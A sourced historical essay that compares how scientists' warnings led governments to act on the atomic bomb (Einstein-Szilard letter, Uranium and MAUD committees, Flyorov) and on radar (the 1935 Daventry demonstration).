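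War broke out in Europe before Sachs could get an appointment, and he did not see Roosevelt until 11 October. By then Szilard and his friends had given him two more weeks before they tried someone else. Sachs had refused to mail the letter because he thought public figures were "punch-drunk with printer's ink" and wanted the president to hear it. At the meeting, however, he gave his own summary, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). He started with nuclear power and medicine and ended with bombs. Roosevelt replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up." He then called in an aide and told him the matter required action.

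### What Einstein's name bought

The result was the Advisory Committee on Uranium, which met ten days later. Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and its members included one officer each from the Army and the Navy. Szilard wanted the government's approval so that he could raise money from private foundations, and he had not planned to ask the government for any. But Edward Teller, another Hungarian-born physicist, passed on a remark from Tuve, who was absent, about how much the research could usefully spend, and the Army's representative, Colonel Keith Adamson, asked Szilard what he needed. Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that might follow.

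Adamson then explained at length that it takes two wars to find out whether a new weapon is any good, and that morale wins wars anyway. Wigner politely suggested that, in that case, the Army's budget could be cut. Adamson told them they could have the money. Szilard told this story many years later and may have embellished it, but the sum is well documented. Briggs reported the transfer of $6,000 to the White House on 20 February 1940, more than six months after Einstein had signed the letter. Smyth records that the project had spent about $3,200 of it by November.

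Szilard had made nearly the same request five days before the committee met. He asked executives at the Union Carbide and Carbon company, who had been expecting Fermi, to lend or give him $2,000 worth of graphite. The research director said that he was a gambling man but could not gamble with the stockholders' money, and the company later offered only to sell the graphite. The company wanted a commercial use, which Szilard could not name, while the government had a war in Europe to think about. Still, unlike Union Carbide, the committee had instructions from the president to look into uranium.

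It isn't clear how much of this access was due to Einstein. Sachs already knew the president and thought that "no scientist could sell it to him". The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), argues that Sachs already knew what fission might do and used the letter as a final excuse to get Roosevelt's attention. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) points out that Roosevelt may never have read it. But Sachs made his offer on condition that Einstein would write. Sachs probably used Einstein's name as a reason to request the meeting and got it because he was Roosevelt's friend.

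Einstein tried again in 1940, after Szilard had heard nothing from Washington for months. Szilard had written a paper on how to achieve a chain reaction, and he proposed to publish it unless the government acted. Einstein described the situation in a letter to Sachs on 7 March, Sachs forwarded it to Roosevelt, and Roosevelt replied on 5 April that the committee should meet again. Briggs was already arranging a meeting and had meant to exclude Szilard and Fermi for secrecy reasons. Sachs protested, and both men attended.

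Both times, Einstein's name got the question onto an official agenda within weeks of the letter reaching the president. The committee still did not hurry or spend much, because Roosevelt passed the matter to officials who had to judge the physics and justify the spending. Einstein's signature did little to help them decide, especially on a letter that called the bomb "much less certain".

### Whether the letter mattered

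The museum says there is "no doubt" that the letter was vital. It reasons that Roosevelt quickly created the Uranium Committee, and that the S-1 Committee, which grew out of it, marked the official shift from research to development in 1941. Smyth's account partly supports this. The original committee moved to a new wartime research agency in June 1940 and became known as the S-1 Section in the summer of 1941. Without the letter, later leaders might have had no such committee to enlarge.

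Wellerstein doubts this. He told Grace that a similar committee would probably have formed elsewhere, for instance at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already looking into fission. The committee's job was to finance experiments. The push for a bomb programme came in 1941 from Britain and from Vannevar Bush, who headed the wartime research agency and took over the committee's work. Smyth says the enlarged committee was "largely superseded" by December 1941. The government therefore kept the committee for two years but put other people in charge when it committed to building the bomb.

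A stronger argument for the letter is that the $6,000 bought graphite that Fermi and Szilard's group needed for measurements at Columbia. By May 1940, the results were better than expected, and Sachs used them to press for more support. In November the university received a $40,000 contract. Wellerstein also accepts that the committee may have kept some scientists working on uranium who would otherwise have moved to different war work. The letter could have sped up American reactor research by some months, even if it did not lead to the decision to build a bomb.

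Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. According to MIRI's summary, *New report*, Szilard's predictions were good, and he and Einstein did alert Roosevelt, but the Uranium Committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Grace credits Szilard with more success in persuading fellow physicists, who already understood the physics, to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused to go along. That campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, though Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

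### Szilard's patent

Szilard's chain-reaction patent is a useful comparison because he was the messenger both times. Grace could not tell whether he meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and concluded that it did neither. Wellerstein thinks he wanted to draw attention to the idea. British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it kept secret, which guaranteed that technical and security officials would look at it closely. Szilard hoped they would then fund an investigation.

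Officials had little reason to take Szilard's patent seriously. In 1934 nobody knew of a nuclear reaction that one neutron could start and that would release two or more. The patent described what would follow if such a reaction existed, but no experiment supported the idea, and Szilard planned to begin his search among the wrong elements. Wellerstein says that officials saw him, "perhaps accurately", as "kind of a crank", and that they may have agreed to keep the patent secret only out of patience.

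Lindemann was well connected, and his support helped get Szilard's patent accepted in 1936, but it could not make up for the missing science. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Before the letter arrived, he learned that fission had been discovered and cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

### Flyorov and the British report in Moscow

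Georgy Flyorov had no famous co-signatory or friend in the Kremlin when he wrote to Stalin in April 1942. He was a 29-year-old physicist serving in the wartime air force. According to The New York Review of Books, he had noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics, and he rightly concluded that the United States had a secret project. The papers had stopped because of a system of voluntary censorship, which had grown partly out of Szilard's campaign and was meant to keep Germany ignorant.

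Before writing to Stalin, Flyorov had failed to convince his colleagues and government officials. He had sent pages of calculations to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, and received no reply. In the letter, he proposed a meeting on nuclear research and warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. The profile *Georgy Flerov*, also by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

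Five months later, on 28 September 1942, Stalin's State Defense Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research. The order, quoted in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), required a report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The Soviet government had other evidence by then, so the order does not show that a young physicist had persuaded Stalin.

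The MAUD Committee's report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, reached Moscow in October 1941 through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), gives two reasons why nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, so a weapon that might take three years to build was not a priority. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that information this good was a trap. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, Beria feared that the British wanted to lure Soviet scientists into an expensive dead end.

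Intelligence about German work then reached Stalin by a different route, and Abram Ioffe, a senior physicist, drafted the September order. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, credit intelligence reports with turning the Kremlin's attention to its own nuclear scientists. This seems right, because the British report gave an amount of uranium and a timetable, and came from a committee that had spent more than a year on the question. Flyorov could offer only his own calculations and an inference from missing articles.

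His letter may still have helped. Soviet officials consulted several scientists before the decision without telling them about the intelligence, so the scientists' opinions were a check on documents that Beria distrusted. An appeal from a physicist who had worked out the danger for himself would have been useful in the same way, but there is no evidence that anyone used it like that. In an earlier appeal, the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* of February 1941, Maslov had told the commissar that a chain reaction in uranium was possible, but no bomb project followed. The main changes between Maslov's letter and Stalin's order were the war and the intelligence.

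The 1942 order began a study. Kurchatov's new laboratory had only 100 staff in 1944, including support workers, and he complained to Beria that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin made the bomb his highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima, when its feasibility was no longer in question.

### Access without influence in 1944–45

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis use the American case in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* to argue that only the decision-maker can reliably affect a decision, and that prestige, expertise, sound reasoning and access to leaders are not enough. Much of their evidence comes from the end of the war, when Szilard and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to shape nuclear policy.

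Bohr was the most famous physicist of the century after Einstein, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, learned how far the American bomb project had got, and began to worry about a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was finished, as a first step towards international control. Churchill angrily rejected the idea. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but in September, CERN Courier reports, he and Churchill signed a note rejecting the proposal and recommending surveillance of Bohr.

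Szilard got an appointment at the White House in the spring of 1945, but President Truman sent him on to James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes wrote that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression. Szilard had already irritated General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and had once wanted to imprison him as a security risk, according to Physics Today.

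Burja and Lerangis show that access does not guarantee influence, but their conclusion is too strong. Frisch and Peierls had no official position, yet their memorandum led to a government committee. Scientists had some effect even on policy. In March 1944 Szilard spent a day discussing international control with Bush, and according to The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians*, the conversation prompted Bush and his deputy to propose control policies to Roosevelt. In *Linkpost*, a review of Burja and Lerangis's report, Langosco (2022) accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with.

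Bohr and Szilard also asked for something different from what Einstein had asked for in 1939. Einstein's letter was a feasibility warning, and an official who cannot judge whether a bomb is possible has good reason to rely on a physicist. By 1944 the leaders already believed a bomb could be built and were paying for it. Bohr's proposal depended on how Stalin would react, and Churchill had no reason to think a physicist knew this better than he did. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's view but came to think it very unlikely that Stalin would have seen the bomb as a common threat. Einstein had also asked for less. His letter led to a few thousand dollars of spending and closed off no options, whereas Bohr wanted two leaders to give up secrecy and Szilard wanted a share in their decisions.

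The scientists' message in 1945 included a feasibility claim that the Soviet Union could soon build its own bomb. American leaders did not accept it. Groves believed that uranium was scarce and tried to keep the world's supply under Western control, but Soviet prospectors found large deposits in occupied Germany in 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

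## The receiving committee: why Britain and the United States acted at different speeds

Roosevelt's Uranium Committee first met in October 1939, almost six months before Britain had a comparable body. Yet Britain authorised a bomb programme in August 1941, while the Americans were still mostly studying nuclear power. Physicists in both countries had access to much the same science. By the autumn of 1939 they had published nearly a hundred papers on fission, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*, and journals kept printing new results until the following spring. The difference in speed probably came from the war, the committees or what each government had asked its committee to find out.

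### How the MAUD Committee worked

George Thomson, who chaired the MAUD Committee, had led a team at Imperial College that tried to start a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, but by February 1940 he had decided the work was not worth continuing. Tizard had once put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to one, but his doubts mattered less after June 1940, when the committee began reporting to the Ministry of Aircraft Production.

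The other founding members were the nuclear physicists James Chadwick, Mark Oliphant, John Cockcroft and Philip Moon, who ran much of the research in their own universities. At Liverpool, Chadwick's group measured how readily uranium splits, which Frisch and Peierls had had to guess. Peierls worked on the theory at Birmingham, and a Cambridge group studied chain reactions. At Oxford, Franz Simon, another refugee from Germany, worked out what a plant for separating uranium-235 would involve. In December 1940 he estimated that it would cover 40 acres, employ 1,200 people, take 12 to 18 months to build and cost about £4 million, a figure nobody could have given officials nine months earlier.

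Britain did not get ahead by spending more on research. Its universities paid for the work until September 1940, when the ministry signed contracts initially worth £7,500 in total (about $30,000). Columbia University's single contract that November was worth more, although the British figure leaves out the professors' salaries, which their universities still paid.

In September 1940 Frisch and Peierls, until then only consultants, joined a new technical subcommittee that handled most of the detailed discussion. The ministry could not employ enemy aliens, but the universities could, so refugees did a large share of the secret work. This arrangement kept Frisch and Peierls involved when new measurements raised their original estimate.

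The committee also looked for reasons a bomb might disappoint. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist at Harvard, had argued that a nuclear explosion would waste most of its energy heating the surrounding air. The Churchill Archives Centre recounts that Chadwick took the question to G. I. Taylor, who was not on the committee but advised the military on bomb damage. Taylor's calculations, together with work by Peierls's group, convinced the committee that the blast would still be enormous.

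Oliphant complained to Chadwick about the committee's "busybodies" and considered starting "a rival show" in a few physics departments, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

### The report of July 1941

The MAUD Committee (1941) told ministers that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief" and had gradually become convinced. It estimated that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant supplying three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that Britain could have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943. That date came from Imperial Chemical Industries, which had consulted an engineer at another large manufacturer, so ministers did not have to rely on academic scientists for it.

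The committee compared the explosion to one that ministers would remember, when a munitions ship blew up in the harbour at Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917 and destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. It also addressed the likely objection to the cost. It conceded that the plant would need the same highly skilled workers as turbine manufacture, but argued that uranium would be cheaper than ordinary explosives for the damage it did.

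The committee acknowledged that the main difficulty was that "the main principle cannot be tested on a small scale". The government would have to pay for nearly everything before it could have a demonstration. The committee therefore wanted planning for the factory to start immediately, but no really large spending until a pilot plant had been tested. It warned that any considerable delay would postpone the bomb by the same amount. It added that the effort would not be wasted if the war ended first, because no country would want to be without such a weapon.

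*The British Mission*, Fakley's 1983 article based on Gowing's official history, describes the formal route to a decision. The committee's findings went through the Ministry of Aircraft Production, a scientific advisory committee and the Chiefs of Staff before they reached Churchill, who was now prime minister. By then Churchill had already decided to proceed, after "a great deal of unofficial lobbying". He could easily have heard about the research from Lindemann, his scientific adviser, who usually attended the technical committee's meetings or sent someone. Lindemann's advice had helped Churchill dismiss the uranium bomb two years earlier. The government then set up Tube Alloys under Wallace Akers of Imperial Chemical Industries, with a senior minister, John Anderson, in charge of policy.

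### The Uranium Committee under Briggs

Roosevelt asked the Uranium Committee to look into the uranium problem, without specifying a bomb. Only Briggs and the two officers were official members. According to the National Academy of Sciences, Roosevelt turned to government employees because he needed secrecy and because his administration and the country's scientists had little confidence in each other. Szilard, Wigner and Teller advised the committee, but none of its members specialized in nuclear physics.

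Smyth thought Szilard's memorandum was more or less the basis of the discussion at the committee's first meeting. A few days later, in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, Szilard (1939) described to Briggs an experiment to start a chain reaction with about 100 tons of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide. He warned that nobody could yet forecast whether it would succeed. In its 1 November report to Roosevelt, the committee mentioned both power and a bomb, but asked specifically for materials to test whether graphite was suitable.

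By the committee's second full meeting, in April 1940, its members knew that slow neutrons split only uranium-235. They had also heard that a large part of a research institute in Berlin was working on uranium. They agreed in general that the work should move faster but recommended nothing definite, because Columbia had not finished measuring the graphite.

In June 1940, the committee moved to the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), Vannevar Bush's wartime agency. The two officers left, and several physicists joined, along with the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey. Fermi, Szilard, Wigner and Teller were still not members, although one member, Gregory Breit, often consulted Wigner and Teller.

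The reorganised committee was scientifically much stronger, but it still moved slowly. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totalling about $300,000. Smyth compares this with several million dollars for the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bush and the NDRC worried that uranium would produce only power, not a weapon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017). The worry was reasonable but partly self-fulfilling, since most of the money went to experiments more likely to lead to a reactor than to show whether a bomb would work.

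### Oliphant's visit

Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941, officially to discuss radar, but also to find out why the Americans had not responded to the British uranium papers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mark Oliphant* quotes his explanation that Briggs, an "inarticulate and unimpressive" man, had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee.

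Briggs had kept the British papers from the physicists on his committee, but his superiors had the most important one, a draft of the MAUD report. The NDRC's London office had sent it in July to Bush and to James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had taken over the NDRC when Bush moved to a higher post. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, describes this draft as the turning point for the American effort. The story of Briggs's safe has nevertheless become the standard example of a warning lost in a bureaucracy.

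Oliphant then went to a meeting of the committee, where the physicist Samuel Allison remembered him explicitly saying "bomb." He told the members that they had no right to work on power plants and that a bomb would cost $25 million. Britain did not have the money or the manpower, he said, so building the bomb was up to them.

Oliphant next visited Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Lawrence had won the Nobel Prize for inventing the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, and was already impatient with the pace of the uranium work. Holden (2018), in *The Indiscretion of Mark Oliphant*, writes that Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, also attended and afterwards called the visit an "indiscretion". Holden agrees that Oliphant broke the secrecy rules but argues that he did so to speed up collaboration. The Australian Academy of Science's *How an Australian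 kick-started the American atomic bomb project* (2018) quotes Holden calling the meeting "a risk-managed event", which is a generous reading. During the same trip, Oliphant told Australia's envoy in Washington about the British research and urged Australia to start its own.

In September, Lawrence discussed uranium with Conant and the physicist Arthur Compton at an anniversary celebration at the University of Chicago. Conant had earlier argued for shelving the project until after the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as replying that they had now shown him plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon" and that the United States had to make it first. Conant had received the British draft two months earlier, so if the wording is accurate, it seems to have taken colleagues he trusted, arguing in person, to change his mind completely.

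Oliphant's visit probably saved weeks rather than years. Bush had started strengthening the uranium programme after reading the draft in July, and Thomson delivered the final MAUD report to Conant on 3 October in any case. Smyth mentions Oliphant only as one of many people whose informal conversations helped. However, the visit gave Bush and Conant several eminent Americans who openly advocated a bomb programme.

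### Three reviews in six months

The Americans were reviewing their own programme while the British were finishing their report. Briggs asked for an impartial assessment in the spring of 1941. At Bush's request, the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee under Compton. The committee produced three reports before the end of the year.

| Date | What the reviewers considered | What they said about a bomb |
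|---|---|---|
| 17 May 1941 | Whether uranium deserved more money and effort | Listed it last of three military uses and did not expect it before 1945 |
| 11 July 1941 | The engineering of the programme | Named no specific military use, though an attached memorandum by Lawrence mentioned a "super bomb" |
| 6 November 1941 | Whether a uranium-235 bomb was possible, and its effect, cost and date | Considered it feasible within three or four years if the country made every possible effort |

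In May, Compton's committee for the National Academy of Sciences put two other uses ahead of the bomb: radioactive material that aircraft could scatter over enemy territory, and a power source for ships. It recommended six months of "intensified effort", mostly to achieve a chain reaction, followed by another review. It congratulated Briggs's committee on its "excellent progress" but advised that researchers should hear more about each other's results. In July the NDRC approved $267,000.

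Bush wanted to know more about the engineering, so he added two industrial engineers for the second report. Compton was in South America that summer, so William Coolidge of General Electric submitted it. The reviewers stressed new findings about plutonium, an element Lawrence's laboratory had recently made that might also work in a bomb, but they did not say how the military could use any of this. Bush was disappointed, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The British draft arrived a few days later.

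For the third report, Bush gave Compton specific questions about critical mass and destructive power, partly to check the British conclusions. The committee again added members, including Kistiakowsky, who had doubted that a nuclear blast would do much damage. This time the committee predicted a bomb of "superlatively destructive power" (National Academy of Sciences, 1941) and called this as certain as any untested prediction could be. It estimated that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million, and everything else about $30 million. It asked for only "some millions of dollars" immediately and suggested reorganising the whole programme.

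The expected date of a bomb hardly changed between May and November 1941. In May the committee had mentioned 1945, and in November it estimated three or four years, which meant late 1944 or 1945. The physics had improved, especially the measurements of uranium-235 and the prospects for separating it. But the May report had treated a bomb as one distant application among several, while the November report dealt only with fission bombs and said they might determine military superiority within a few years.

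It isn't clear how far the November report was an independent check on the British one. Smyth calls the two independent because the Academy's committee never received the MAUD report, but Fakley says it had copies. The November report suggests something in between. The committee used a secret British paper and discussed Taylor's conclusion about the blast, but admitted that it had not seen his calculation. It also expected each kilogram of uranium to do only about a fifth of the damage that the MAUD Committee had predicted. The Academy's committee had evidently done its own work, even if it knew what answer the British had reached.

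The Americans were also more cautious than the British about cost and time. The MAUD Committee's estimate of £5 million was about $20 million, well below the American range. Both estimates were far too low, since the expected cost of the whole project had passed $1 billion by 1943. The American caution about time was justified, as the first bomb was ready in July 1945, within the Academy committee's estimate of three to four years but more than a year and a half after the British target.

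### Bush goes to Roosevelt

On 9 October 1941, four weeks before Compton submitted the third report, Bush met Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. He summarised the British findings, discussed how much a bomb might cost and how long it might take, and emphasised that all of this was uncertain. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt said he could find the money and told Bush to move as fast as possible, but not to go beyond research and development without asking again. He also allowed Bush to discuss construction needs with the Army.

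The president restricted policy decisions to himself, Wallace, Bush, Conant, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff. Two days later he wrote to Churchill to suggest that the two countries coordinate their work. Bush (1942) confirms the date of the meeting in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* and reports that he had since hurried the work along "in every way possible".

Roosevelt had already approved a larger effort before the Academy's report existed, mainly because of British work. Bush sent him the report on 27 November 1941, and Roosevelt did not return it until 19 January 1942, with a short note that began "OK". By then Bush had appointed new programme leaders and removed uranium from the NDRC, and Lawrence had received $400,000. These dates do not support Fakley's claim that Roosevelt ordered an all-out programme on the basis of the report.

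At the October meeting, Roosevelt promised money from a special source and put some of the most senior people in the government in charge. This was much more than another study, but not yet a full commitment, because he left the decision about production for later.

### Why Britain was faster

The simplest explanation is that Britain was at war. German bombers were attacking British cities while the MAUD Committee worked, and Chadwick and his colleagues feared that a German bomb could end the war within weeks. Urey and Pegram visited Britain in the autumn of 1941, and Smyth thought the urgency they brought home mattered more than the data. He also believed the approach of war had made Americans willing to spend sums that would have seemed enormous in 1940.

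But war could also slow the research. When it began in 1939, Britain moved people and equipment from uranium to more promising defence work, and little happened on uranium until the memorandum arrived six months later. The United States spent millions on radar while it was still neutral, and Roosevelt gave Bush his instructions two months before Pearl Harbor. War made officials more willing to pay for weapons, but they first had to believe that uranium would produce one.

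Oliphant blamed Briggs, with some justification. A more energetic chairman would have circulated the British papers, and the original committee of one administrator and two officers could not have assessed them without help. The committee's abilities are harder to blame after June 1940, when Urey, Tuve and Breit belonged to it. Compton's reviewers were also very distinguished, and in May 1941 they praised Briggs and put the bomb last on their list. Five of them, including Compton and Lawrence, also signed the November report, so greater ability does not explain their change of view over those six months.

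By November they had new measurements and news from Britain, but they were also answering a different question. In May they had to say whether uranium research deserved more support, and in November whether a particular kind of bomb would work. The MAUD Committee had been working on the second question since April 1940, because Frisch and Peierls had raised it in their memorandum. Briggs's committee had begun with Szilard's question, whether a chain reaction was possible in ordinary uranium.

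Szilard's question was sensible, but it took a long time to answer and was not the most important one for deciding on a uranium-235 bomb. Fermi's experiments at Columbia needed tons of very pure material that American industry could barely supply. To sustain a chain reaction, every hundred neutrons must produce at least a hundred more. Smyth records that Fermi's result in the autumn of 1941 was about 87. The project had still not passed the Uranium Committee's chosen test when Bush went to Roosevelt, but he could go anyway because the British had been working on a different question.

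The MAUD Committee based its estimate of the size of a bomb partly on an American measurement. Chadwick had sent the Americans a list of the measurements he wanted, and in 1941 Tuve's group in Washington measured how readily a tiny sample of uranium-235 split. Tuve sat on the Uranium Committee, which could have made the same kind of estimate, but nobody had asked it to.

The committees' effect on each country's speed is hard to separate from the effect of the memorandum that Thomson's committee received. By the spring of 1940, American physicists suspected that concentrated uranium-235 would explode, but none of them had given the government a short document containing a number and a request to check it. If Briggs had received one in October 1939, his committee might have behaved more like Thomson's, or he might have put the document in his safe and not acted on it.

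Bush's access to the president explains how quickly the Americans moved at the end. From June 1941 he ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, where he reported directly to Roosevelt and could use the authority of the White House with other agencies, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes. He obtained the president's approval less than three months after receiving the British draft. Thomson had no such position, and his report had to pass through several committees, but lobbying made up for these disadvantages, and Britain took about a month after the MAUD Committee finished.

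Access to the president does not explain the long delay before that. Roosevelt had created Briggs's committee himself, and it sent its first report straight to him eleven days after its first meeting. Bush had been in charge of uranium research since June 1940 and could probably have raised it with Roosevelt at any time. He did not press for a bomb programme until the British gave him a cost, a date and good reason to think it would produce a weapon.

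## Demonstrations: how a field test won money for radar

The Air Ministry had an easier decision about radar in 1935 than ministers later had about the atomic bomb, which nobody could test on a small scale. Two radio researchers could test the main principle of radar in a morning, using an existing BBC transmitter.

### The question about a death ray

In 1934 the Royal Air Force staged mock raids on London. Well over half the bombers reached their targets unopposed, although the defenders knew the routes and targets in advance. The Army hoped to detect raiders with huge concrete mirrors that focused the sound of aircraft onto microphones. Harry Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, arranged for Air Marshal Hugh Dowding to see this equipment, but the noise of a passing milk cart ruined the demonstration. According to Penley's *Early Radar History*, the failure worried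 Wimperis's assistant, A. P. Rowe, so much that he gathered all the ministry's files on air defence.

Rowe found just 53 files, according to Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision*. He warned Wimperis that Britain would probably lose any war that started within ten years unless science found a new method of defence. In November, Wimperis proposed a committee of outside scientists, and the air minister agreed. Henry Tizard chaired it, and the members included the Nobel Prize-winning physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett. Wimperis was the only official among the members, and Rowe was the secretary. A minister told the House of Commons that a small committee would make the fastest progress and would invite other scientists to give evidence (Hansard, 1935).

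Wimperis's first question was whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. Inventors had been promising such a "death ray" for years. British officials reportedly offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards, and *How RADAR was born* (The RAF at Omaha Beach) says nobody claimed the prize.

Hill estimated how much energy would harm a person, and Wimperis sent the figures to Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the Radio Research Station at Slough. Watson-Watt left a note for his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, asking how much radio power would heat eight pints of water from 98°F to 105°F at a distance of five kilometres. Wilkins guessed that the water stood for an airman's blood, according to Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins*.

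His answer ruled out the death ray. In Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, Robert Hanbury Brown, who later worked for Watson-Watt, gives the figures that went to the ministry. Warming a man by 2°C in ten minutes at a range of only 600 metres would take about 30 megawatts, even with an aerial that concentrated the beam. The BBC's short-wave station at Daventry transmitted at 10 kilowatts, about a three-thousandth of that. A metal aircraft would also shield its crew.

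Wilkins then suggested, unprompted, that aircraft might be detected by the radio waves they reflected, since Post Office engineers had noticed that passing aircraft disturbed reception. Watson-Watt ended his reply to the ministry by mentioning the "less unpromising" problem of radio detection and offering to send figures. At its first meeting, on 28 January 1935, the Tizard Committee told Rowe to get them. Wimperis had asked about a death ray, but the committee was free to pursue detection because its task was to find any new method of air defence.

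### The arithmetic in the memorandum

Watson-Watt sent a first draft of his memorandum on 12 February. Its central argument was a short calculation by Wilkins, who treated a bomber's wings as an aerial. A metal wing 25 metres across responds most strongly to radio waves twice that length, so he assumed a wavelength of 50 metres. He also assumed the aircraft was six kilometres up and six kilometres away along the ground, which put it about 8.5 kilometres from the transmitter.

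The original workings seem to be lost, but Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, reconstructed them from the results that Watson-Watt quoted. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every ampere of current in the transmitting aerial, the radio wave has a strength of about 14 millivolts per metre when it reaches the aircraft.
2. That wave drives a current of about 1.5 milliamperes through the wings.
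3. The wings send out a wave of their own, which reaches the ground with a strength of about 20 microvolts per metre.

Short-wave broadcasting stations used about 15 amperes. Watson-Watt made a generous allowance for losses and predicted an echo of roughly a tenth of a millivolt per metre, which ordinary receivers could pick up. Austin used textbook formulas to reproduce the first two results exactly and came close to the third (he got 15 microvolts). He describes the exercise as an engineer's back-of-the-envelope calculation.

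Watson-Watt distrusted his estimate because the method was so simple and the result so favourable. He admitted he was nervous that they had "got a factor of ten wrong", but added that even this would not be fatal. His estimate, like the American figures for critical mass in 1941, could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

An air marshal could not be expected to assess the strength of an echo in microvolts, but Watson-Watt also explained how he would use the echo. He would time short pulses to find an aircraft's range, combine three ranges to fix its position on a map, and perhaps measure its bearing and height with a direction-finder. Scientists already used pulses to measure the height of the ionosphere (the layers of the upper atmosphere that reflect radio waves) and direction-finders to locate thunderstorms, so the main doubt was whether the echo would be strong enough.

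### Dowding's condition

The committee liked the memorandum, and Wimperis asked Dowding, who ran the RAF's research and development, for £10,000 to investigate. Dowding was very interested but wanted a simple practical demonstration before committing scarce funds.

Accounts differ about when he released the money. Austin says he provided it before the test, as an act of faith, while Penley says it came afterwards. According to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*, officials proposed the grant at once but made it conditional on a successful test, which probably explains the disagreement.

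Heinrich Hertz had shown in the 1880s that objects reflect radio waves, and in 1922 the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi had described reflections from metal objects miles away, so it isn't obvious why anyone needed a test. Scanlan, in *Chain Home Radar*, wonders whether the point was to convince "some bureaucrat who held the purse strings", but he also reports another historian's view that the test was to check Wilkins's calculations, the only numerical estimates anyone had. Both explanations can be true, because Dowding could not check the physics himself and the physicists had just told him they might be wrong by a factor of ten.

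### A morning near Daventry

Wilkins proposed using the BBC transmitter at Daventry, which saved the researchers from building one. It broadcast at 49.8 metres, almost exactly the wavelength in his calculation. On the evening of 25 February he and a driver put up two aerials in a farmer's field near the village of Weedon. Their receiver, which the research station normally used to study the ionosphere, sat in a converted ambulance.

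The waves straight from Daventry were far stronger than any echo, so Wilkins connected the two aerials to cancel these direct signals. A wave reflected from an aircraft would arrive at a different angle, escape the cancellation and move the trace on a cathode-ray tube.

The next morning a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam while Wilkins, Watson-Watt and Rowe, the committee's only observer, watched the tube. Austin wrote in 1999 that the experiment went exactly to plan. But according to his later, fuller account, which IET Archives' *80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015) summarises, the pilot flew too far east on the first run and nothing appeared. On the next two runs the trace moved in what Wilkins called a "rhythmic beating". The researchers estimated that they could follow the aircraft for about eight miles, and Watson-Watt is supposed to have told Rowe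 that Britain was an island again.

The test took place two weeks after the first draft of the memorandum. The ministry quickly released the £10,000, and by 13 May a small team was at work at Orford Ness, on the Suffolk coast.

### Why eight miles was enough

Watson-Watt's remark was premature, because the researchers had not demonstrated an air defence system. The BBC transmitted a continuous wave, not pulses, so the researchers could not time an echo to measure the bomber's range. They did not measure its direction either, and already knew roughly where it was because they had told the pilot where to fly. Detection at eight miles was also of little military use, because it would have given about two minutes' warning. The RAF wanted to detect aircraft at 100 miles, according to Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration*.

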